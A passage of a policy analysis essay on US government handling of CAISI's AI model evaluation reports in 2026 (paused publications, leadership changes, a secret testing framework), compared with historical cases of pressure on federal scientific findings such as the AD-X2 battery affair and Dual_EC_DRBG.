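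The published summaries of the Journal's story don't limit the order to American models either. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes it as covering "leading AI models". So a second explanation is that officials paused reports on all models in June and then made an exception for Chinese ones. The pause itself probably remained in place, because it was meant to last while the government carried out the executive order, and the White House finished the testing framework for that order only in August.

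The second explanation is somewhat better supported. Whichever is correct, CAISI has published reports on Chinese models and none on American ones since July. The text of the order would show what officials intended, but no one has made it public. There is also no evidence that Budd's letter changed anyone's mind, although the GLM-5.2 report appeared three weeks after it.

The Associated Press wrote in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research". That is too broad, as the center had published its GLM-5.3 assessment only 52 days earlier. NIST's list of the center's news for early December shows no later report on a particular model, but it includes two drafts of technical guidance, one on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do and the other on preparing for incidents while training and testing models.

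NIST could also be clearer about changes to its publications. It revised UK AISI and CAISI's page on Kimi K3 on 12 August without saying what had changed. It had done the same with the press release on DeepSeek the year before.

### The security argument for secrecy

According to the Journal, the directive came as officials worried that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. They had good reason to worry, because Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to selected companies and organizations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic. An attacker with Mythos could have found many of them too. A report explaining how testers got past such a model's safeguards would be dangerous to publish, at least until the company had fixed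 the problem.

The argument for secrecy is much weaker for scores. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report included Mythos Preview's hacking scores for comparison. Mythos was the only model that press accounts named in connection with the pause, and the report came out five weeks later. NIST probably would not have posted a measurement of the ability that had worried officials if it thought the score needed to stay secret.

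There are better reasons to treat American and Chinese models differently. CAISI sees unreleased American models only with their developers' agreement, and a company that expects public embarrassment may stop cooperating. A company can also fix a closed model for all its users after a private warning. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a public warning is almost the only protection a government can offer.

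These reasons don't depend on anyone's politics, and a Democratic administration might well accept them. They would justify delaying a report on an American model until its developer had fixed the faults, but not withholding it forever. The British institute lets developers fix faults first and still has findings published. Transformer found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found. Neither company's documentation lists any found by CAISI.

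It isn't clear that the companies wanted silence. OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI in the week before the Journal's story.

### Chris Fall's resignation and an acting head

Fall took over from Burns in April and resigned in July. The Commerce Department confirmed this, according to Axios' *Scoop*, which quotes two named spokespeople. One of them, Kristen Eichamer, said Raman would "continue to oversee CAISI" and serve as its acting director. An unnamed department official said Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. The department expected to announce a new director within weeks, but by 8 November, 16 weeks later, the center still had none.

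Fall resigned three days after NIST posted the GLM-5.2 report, which included some favorable findings about a Chinese model's security. There is no evidence that the two events are connected. If Raman had been looking at candidates for weeks, the department knew about the vacancy before the report came out.

The arrangement weakens the center's position. Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, has the technical background for the job, but he also runs all of NIST, and the President appointed him. If CAISI had a separate director, an official who wanted to delay a report would have to persuade or overrule someone whose main job is to defend the center's work. Raman has many other programs to protect, and a dispute over one chatbot report could lose him support for the rest.

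### Questions from Congress

On 3 August, five Democratic senators wrote to Lutnick, Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Cairncross, Kratsios and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, about the government's handling of new AI models (U.S. Senate, 2026). The list of addressees suggests how many offices had a say by then. In a press release, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), the senators complained that the standards for judging a model's security risk were opaque and that the administration had responded haphazardly to models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

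In a letter of 13 August about CAISI itself, Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the removal of both directors, the deletion of the page on testing agreements and the block on model reports, and to answer by 1 September. He wrote that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Fall and Burns, though earlier in the letter he wrote that Fall had resigned. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation. Fall may have left under pressure, but Khanna's letter contains no evidence of it.

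Khanna, a leading Democrat, also asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for Communist Party propaganda and censorship, a test it had left out of its latest reports. He was objecting that the Trump administration had stopped following its own political instruction. He called the omission a refusal to publish, which assumes that CAISI still had results to publish. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), his staff linked the omission to the lack of a permanent director, but CAISI had already left the test out of its reports on DeepSeek V4 in May and GLM-5.2 in July, when Fall was still in charge.

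CAISI did not bring back the test in September, when its assessment of GLM-5.3 dealt with hacking. Congress can demand explanations, but it cannot directly make CAISI publish a result without passing a law or issuing a subpoena, and Democrats were in the minority in both chambers.

### A testing framework that outsiders can't read

*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the White House finished the voluntary framework for testing new models in August 2026 but did not release it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. The government handed over 132 pages in mid-September, but the critic Gary Marcus thought they disclosed very little (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

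The two sides agreed that month on what the government would produce. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the National Cyber Director's office then declined, in a letter to Protect Democracy, to hand over key documents. This is better evidence than anything on the June pause because a government office put its refusal in writing. The same office, Cairncross's, reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing.

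The government has a case for keeping some of the framework secret. Developers could train on published questions, and attackers who knew which abilities the government tests could work out which ones it doesn't. But the framework also has to set rules that wouldn't help an attacker, such as who decides that a model is too dangerous and whether a company can appeal. Unless those rules are public, outsiders can't tell whether the government treats companies it dislikes the same way as those it likes. Anthropic would have particular reason to ask about this after Burns's removal and the Pentagon dispute.

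A secret threshold would also make any later verdict on a model hard to check, since readers couldn't tell whether the government had set the threshold before or after seeing the scores.

### Closer to the White House

CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence between 17 September, when it published the GLM-5.3 assessment under its old name, and early November. This was its second new name in less than a year and a half, and it follows Trump's preferred term for AI. The term also appears, abbreviated, in the title of one of the two draft technical guidance documents on NIST's list, "Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, so a foreign reader might mistake a manual on testing current chatbots for something more alarming. The word doesn't affect any measurement,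 but its use shows how quickly the President's vocabulary can get into NIST's technical documents.

On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials. The two requested anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions. The article, as carried by ABC News, doesn't name the office. Its headline describes the staff as already reporting to the White House, but the former officials spoke of a request and of conversations still going on. The White House did not answer specific questions and instead described Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

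Two people with knowledge of the conversations are thin evidence for such a serious claim, but they are better than one, and the claim fits what happened in April and June. The critics the AP describes mainly worry that officials will alter or mute findings to please American technology companies. That danger is different from a slanted report on DeepSeek and harder to detect, because if officials mute a finding about an unreleased American model, nothing is published.

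Others told the AP that a closer link could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June support their case on influence, since even an independent office can do no good if decision-makers don't read its work. When the government blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable through export controls, CAISI seems to have tested the model only days earlier, and Fall had reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. According to Transformer, this had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among people with influence over the President, including Wiles, Bessent and the former AI adviser David Sacks.

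The British institute shows that closeness to power need not ruin a testing office. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the national cybersecurity agency. Leung's double role is public, so readers of the institute's reports can take it into account. They could not do so if the arrangement were informal and the other office unnamed, and staff who receive an improper request by phone have no written order to show an inspector or a congressional committee.

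Some members of Congress want to give CAISI influence by law instead. The bill that the House science committee approved in June would write the center's duties into statute and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed. It also calls for a study of moving the center out of NIST. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorize $100 million and let the center license the private auditors of AI companies. Neither bill would stop a President from dismissing a director, but a director could cite duties set by Congress when told to drop a subject. In November the center's allocation was still $10 million a year, despite its closeness to the White House.

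## Earlier attempts to change US agencies' findings

In 1953 a Commerce Secretary forced out the head of the National Bureau of Standards (renamed NIST in 1988) after the bureau's tests found a commercial product worthless. Half a century later, NIST put an algorithm into a national standard because an intelligence agency wanted it there. Two other cases involve the government's weather forecasts and job statistics. All four cases eventually became public, so they can't show how often such pressure succeeds unnoticed.

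| Case | Where pressure acted | Did the finding change? | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery additive, 1953 | Release, then the director's job | No, but the department withdrew the publications | A newspaper column, one week after officials demanded the resignation |
| Dual_EC_DRBG, 2005–2013 | Choice of method | No, but the standard disregarded known flaws | Researchers' warnings, then leaked documents |
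| Hurricane Dorian, 2019 | Release (wording) | No, but the parent agency disowned the forecasters' message | The agency's own statement, then two investigations |
| Job figures, August 2025 | The commissioner's job, after release | No | The President announced the dismissal |

### A battery additive that did nothing

A car battery makes current by turning the material on its lead plates into lead sulfate. If it stands discharged for too long, the sulfate hardens into large crystals and the battery becomes difficult to charge. Salesmen had offered powders and liquids for this problem since about 1915. The bureau began testing them in 1919 and never found one that helped. It published its conclusions about the products as a class, without naming brands. According to *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of NIST's official history, tests for regulators took only 0.05 percent of the bureau's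 budget.

Jess Ritchie, a former bulldozer operator in Oakland, California, sold a powder called AD-X2 and wanted the bureau to exempt it from that verdict. He had many satisfied customers, some of them battery technicians at military bases, and a retired Berkeley chemistry professor as a consultant. The bureau's chemists found that AD-X2 was a mixture of Epsom salt and Glauber's salt, which many earlier powders had also contained. The instructions told users to charge the battery slowly, which can revive a hardened battery without any powder. A customer who followed them would often see an improvement but had no untreated battery for comparison.

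The bureau tested AD-X2 for the Federal Trade Commission, which polices false advertising, and the Post Office, which polices mail fraud. In January 1951 the bureau published Circular 504, which found no benefit from such powders and identified them only by code. Ritchie's quarterly sales fell from $75,000 at the start of that year to $40,000 at the end. He urged his distributors to write to Congress, and 28 senators and one congressman then wrote to the bureau.

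Requests for new tests came from several agencies and a congressional committee, as APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2024) recounts. Allen Astin, the bureau's new head, agreed to one more. He used a procedure that Ritchie had supplied, with some changes, and supervised the test himself in May 1952:

1. The staff put AD-X2 into half of the batteries, chosen at random, and left the others untreated.
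2. Astin alone kept the list, so the scientists who took the measurements didn't know which batteries were which.
3. A panel that included Ritchie's own people then inspected the plates of five treated and five untreated batteries.

The panel couldn't tell the five treated batteries from the five untreated ones. Someone guessing would pick all five treated batteries correctly once in 252 tries on average, so a perfect score would have been strong evidence for Ritchie. The electrical measurements showed no benefit either. Ritchie rejected the result because the two sides disagreed about when to add water, a point Astin believed they had settled, though only orally.

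In December 1952 the staff of the Senate's small business committee announced that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had found the opposite. The committee's press release called AD-X2 valuable "beyond reasonable doubt", but left out a caution from a member of the MIT team, who couldn't connect the effects with any benefit in normal use. The bureau then found that MIT had used acid so dilute that it occurs only in nearly flat batteries. It could confirm only one of MIT's eight findings, that treated cells gave off smaller bubbles while charging, and ordinary salts had the same effect.

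### The Secretary steps in

Sinclair Weeks, a businessman, became Commerce Secretary under President Eisenhower in January 1953. AD-X2 had seemed to revive a battery at a company where he was a director. On 24 February the Post Office ordered Ritchie's mail stopped on grounds of fraud. Three days later the Postmaster General suspended the order at Weeks's request.

Craig Sheaffer, the assistant secretary who supervised the bureau, investigated the matter for Weeks. On 4 March he ordered the bureau to stop giving out information on battery additives. People who wrote in received a form letter saying that the department was studying the question. A department official told the bureau to burn its copies of Circular 504 but settled for having them locked away, and the head of the photographic laboratory copied the underlying data to be safe. In April the department also began reviewing proposed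 publications in advance. According to the cover of the National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953), dated 16 April, only the Commerce Department could release the report to the public.

Astin had tried for weeks to see the Secretary. On 24 March Sheaffer called him in and told him that Weeks, the Secretary, wanted his resignation. A week later Weeks testified to the Senate that he was not a scientist himself, but that the bureau had not been "sufficiently objective" because it ignored "the play of the market place".

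Weeks wanted sales and testimonials to count as evidence, which would have changed the method. He did not ask for a different measurement, but he kept the existing result from the public in the meantime. His complaint had some basis. Regulators relied on the bureau, so a mistake by its staff could ruin a small company. The bureau had also broken its own policy by letting a business association name AD-X2 in a bulletin, and in 1949 its battery chief had avoided admitting that he had already tested the powder.

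Henry Wallace, Commerce Secretary under a Democratic president, had also overruled the bureau about a product. In 1946 he retracted a letter in which an earlier director had called a waterproof paint no better than its competitors. The governor of Georgia had complained on behalf of people who hoped to sell the paint. The bureau then mailed out a summary of its measurements without the director's judgment.

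### Protest, outside review and a mixed outcome

The columnist Drew Pearson reported Astin's removal on 31 March in the Washington Post and some 300 other newspapers. Physicists began organizing the same day, and the American Physical Society and the Federation of American Scientists both protested. According to Schooley's *Allen V. Astin*, about 400 of the bureau's staff threatened to leave. The threat was especially serious because the bureau also designed weapons. Its head of weapons research warned that losing staff would set back the country's guided missile program.

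Weeks also needed the scientists' help with an outside review he had promised. He asked the National Academy of Sciences to carry out part of it, but the academy's president, Detlev Bronk, refused unless Astin stayed for the time being. Bronk also sat on the bureau's Visiting Committee, a group of outside experts established by law to advise the Secretary. On 17 April, the day before Astin's resignation was to take effect, Weeks announced that Astin would stay temporarily, and in August he made him permanent. Sheaffer resigned in September.

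In October 1953 the academy's committee reported that the bureau's battery work was excellent and that the evidence supported the bureau's position that AD-X2 had no merit. A second committee, which reviewed the bureau as a whole, recommended dividing responsibility for commercial product tests between the Secretary and the director, so that the bureau would deal only with the science. The bureau eventually stopped testing commercial products.

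The protest saved Astin's job but did less to protect the finding. According to the NIST history, nobody appears to have ever lifted the ban on distributing Circular 504. The Post Office permanently canceled its fraud order, and in 1956 the Federal Trade Commission dismissed its first case against Ritchie. He lost only when he began advertising that the government had tested and approved his product. The senators who had questioned Astin for two days still thought it was unresolved whether AD-X2 worked.

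The historian Joseph Martin argues in Physics Today (Martin 2025) that the scientists' victory was political and institutional rather than based on their facts. Even the Visiting Committee doubted Astin at first and considered using the affair to install someone it liked better. He won people over more by his conduct than by his statistics. One of the last tests used batteries that the bureau had put into routine service in 1953, with the powder in three cells and none in three others. After ten and a half years, the treated cells averaged 3.5 percent of the untreated cells' capacity.

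### A random-number standard with a possible trapdoor

Computers make encryption keys from numbers that should be unpredictable, and anyone who can predict the numbers can read messages encrypted with those keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating such numbers. The NSA, which both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, supplied two of the four, including Dual_EC_DRBG.

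This generator keeps a secret number *s* and uses two public points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. At each step it does two things:

1. It computes *sQ* and outputs most of that point's horizontal coordinate.
2. It computes *sP* and takes that point's horizontal coordinate as the next secret number.

Whoever chooses the points can pick *Q* first and then set *P* = *dQ*, where *d* is a number that nobody else knows. That person can work back from an output to the point *sQ*. The generator drops only 16 bits of the coordinate, which leaves about 65,000 possibilities for a computer to try. Multiplying the right point by *d* gives

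*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*,

and the horizontal coordinate of *sP* is the next secret number. From there every later output is predictable.

The NSA chose *P* and *Q*. Researchers pointed out the possible trapdoor in 2005, and in 2006 others showed that the output was slightly biased, which violated NIST's own requirements. NIST kept the algorithm at the NSA's urging. In a 2014 review by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten concluded that the trapdoor very probably existed. He also believed that NIST had acted in good faith. Its staff had asked whether the NSA had built a trapdoor, when they should have refused any algorithm that could contain one. They could easily have generated new points in public.

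NIST then had no expert on elliptic curves and trusted the National Security Agency, which had many, so the NSA did not have to threaten anyone. John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, acknowledged this in a conference talk (Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*). He also blamed the small group of editors for brushing aside outside criticism, and he faulted poor records that made it hard to reconstruct who had decided what.

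Specialists knew of the danger years before the public did, and one described it in *Wired* in 2007. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number and would not withdraw the algorithm. NIST changed its advice only in September 2013, days after news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden described an NSA program to weaken commercial encryption. It formally withdrew its support in April 2014, according to FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014).

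Afterwards NIST decided to list NSA co-authors by name, publish its answers to all public comments and hire more cryptographers. Kelsey thought most of the new procedures would not be enough without independent expertise and a different attitude toward the NSA. The law still directs NIST to consult the NSA on security standards.

### Hurricane Dorian and the Birmingham forecasters

On 1 September 2019 President Trump tweeted that Alabama was among the states that Hurricane Dorian would probably hit harder than expected. The National Weather Service's Birmingham office, which was getting questions from worried residents, tweeted that "Alabama will NOT see any impacts from #Dorian". Investigators found no evidence that its forecasters had seen the President's tweet. The storm came ashore in North Carolina and had no major effect on Alabama.

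Four days later the acting White House chief of staff, Mick Mulvaney, asked Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross for "a correction or an explanation or both". The weather service belongs to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which, like NIST, is part of the Commerce Department. On 6 September, at the department's direction, NOAA issued an unsigned statement criticizing the Birmingham tweet for using "absolute terms" that didn't match the probabilities in the official forecasts.

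The pressure affected the wording of the release, but nobody changed a forecast. The release may have been correct in a narrow sense, since the forecasts had given some chance of strong winds in Alabama, but forecasters have to turn small probabilities into advice. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NOAA's September 6, 2019, Statement About Hurricane Dorian Forecasts* (2020) found that the Birmingham office had acted properly. The Inspector General warned that the rebuke could make forecasters hesitate next time, and reported that some NOAA employees had assumed jobs were at stake.

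A separate panel found that NOAA's acting head, Neil Jacobs, and his communications director, Julie Roberts, had broken the agency's scientific-integrity policy, according to NOAA's *Memo for the Record* (2022). They had twice recommended removing the reference to the Birmingham office and released the statement with the reference still in, according to CNN (2020). The panel rejected another complaint, about limits on talking to the press during the emergency, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported.

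Jacobs replied that the panel had never disputed the statement's scientific accuracy and that the policy didn't apply to it. No one was punished (WCCB Charlotte's *Panel*). Roberts moved to another senior job in the department. In 2025 Trump nominated Jacobs to lead NOAA, and the Senate confirmed him.

In June 2020 the Inspector General finished her report on how the public statement came about, and then complained to Ross that the department was holding up publication with vague claims of privilege, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Chairwoman Johnson Raises Concern Over Halted Hurricane Dorian IG Report* (2020).

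### The job figures of August 2025

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), part of the Labor Department, estimated that the economy had added 73,000 jobs in July. It also lowered its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. Trump announced the same day that he was dismissing the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged.

Revisions of this kind are routine. The BLS surveys employers each month, publishes a first estimate before all the answers are in, and revises it twice as the rest arrive. The margin of error for one month's change is roughly 136,000 jobs, so the July figure was compatible with no growth. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed commissioner in his first term, called the dismissal groundless and explained that a commissioner doesn't see the numbers until the staff have finished them.

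The dismissal came after that report was published, so it could only have influenced the next ones, and they don't suggest that it did. The BLS evidently kept publishing bad news without a permanent commissioner. In September it reported only 22,000 new jobs for August and revised June to a loss. A few days later it estimated, largely from state unemployment insurance records, that the economy had 911,000 fewer jobs in March 2025 than the bureau had previously reported. Trump's first choice as successor, the economist E. J. Antoni, had suggested suspending the monthly report, and the White House withdrew his nomination at the end of September.

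The dismissal was the most open of the four cases. Publicity helps an official frighten statisticians, but it doesn't help get the public to believe a doctored figure. The dismissal still damaged trust, because any strong jobs report afterward would raise the suspicion that someone had been afraid to publish a weak one.

### The rules, and who enforces them

Most federal science agencies adopted a scientific-integrity policy after President Obama called for one in 2009. NOAA's policy, which Jacobs quoted in his reply to the panel (NOAA 2022), prohibits plagiarism, inventing or falsifying results, and deliberately circumventing the research process. Without the last prohibition, the panel would have had little basis for criticizing the Dorian statement, which falsified no data.

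A 2008 Commerce Department order on public communications is more directly relevant to CAISI's reports. It requires researchers to get their agency's approval before releasing official research, but bars the agency from basing that decision on what the research implies for policy, budgets or management. An official who held back a CAISI report because it embarrassed the Secretary would break that rule. However, the rule applies only to research that scientists ordinarily publish and excludes proprietary and classified information, so it may not cover a test of an unreleased American model.

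In January 2021 President Biden told agencies to put a senior career employee in charge of scientific integrity. Career employees keep their posts when administrations change. Trump's executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, signed on 23 May 2025, brought back the integrity policies in force on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, until agencies wrote new ones. It also told each agency head to have a "senior appointee", meaning a political one, handle alleged violations. That appointee can have scientific information corrected and refer staff for discipline, and the order allows no other process for complaints under the policies.

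Much of the order is hard to object to. It calls for scientists to make their work reproducible, be open about errors and uncertainty, and accept negative results, and it directs agencies to publish the data and models behind influential findings. If CAISI followed this literally, it would have to publish more of its benchmarks and scores. Supporters can also argue that someone answerable to voters should oversee the rules, and that nobody was punished under the old system for the Dorian statement. Thousands of scientists signed an open letter against the order, mainly because it lets political appointees decide which research counts as sound.

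In the Dorian case, NOAA's scientific integrity officer combined the complaints and sent them to an outside body, which found against the agency's head. Under the 2025 order, the Commerce Secretary would presumably choose who handles such complaints, even though the Secretary's office had directed NOAA to issue the statement. The order leaves the Inspector General in place, with powers that come from a statute. But the Inspector General expressly declined to judge the science in 2020, and Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general across the government in January 2025.

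### How far the comparison with CAISI goes

The clearest parallel is between March 1953, when Sheaffer stopped the bureau's publications while the department studied the question, and June 2026, when White House officials reportedly paused CAISI's reports while the government carried out an executive order. Anyone who wrote to the bureau in 1953 received a letter admitting the ban, whereas the evidence for the 2026 pause comes from unnamed sources. The White House's removal of CAISI's director after four days resembles Astin's dismissal in speed and authority, but nobody has linked it to a test result.

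The cases are less useful for understanding CAISI's reports about Chinese models. In 1953 Ritchie, who had allies in the Senate, wanted a more favorable finding on his own product. DeepSeek has no such allies in Washington, and officials did not press an agency to find fault with a foreign product in any of the four cases. An American AI company that wanted CAISI to soften a report would be much closer to Ritchie's position, though with far more money. The bureau also tried to avoid such disputes by leaving brand names out of its publications, while CAISI names the models it tests in its report titles.

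The executive order of June 2026 gave the NSA a central role in testing models' hacking ability. The NSA knows more about hacking than anyone at NIST, but it also exploits software flaws for intelligence, so its interest in what to measure and publish may differ from the public's. A government tester who simply accepts the NSA's choice of benchmark could repeat the mistake NIST made when it deferred to the NSA's expertise on Dual_EC_DRBG, even if nobody gives an improper order.

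Scientists would probably have less leverage now than they had in 1953. Weeks faced the loss of hundreds of staff and a delay to the missile program, and he needed the cooperation of an academy that was willing to refuse him. CAISI's six teams could resign without delaying a weapons program, and most of their members could find better-paid work at the companies they test. The Visiting Committee still exists under a longer name. NIST reports to it on CAISI's work, and it could again ask for an outside review.

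Outsiders had some way to check the facts in all four cases. Anyone could buy AD-X2 and test it on a dozen old batteries. Mathematicians could study Dual_EC_DRBG on paper, though they couldn't prove that the NSA held the secret number. The hurricane missed Alabama, and state records provide a check on the job survey. Outsiders can test Chinese open-weight models about as easily as AD-X2, at least on public benchmarks, but they have no such check on CAISI's tests of unreleased American models.
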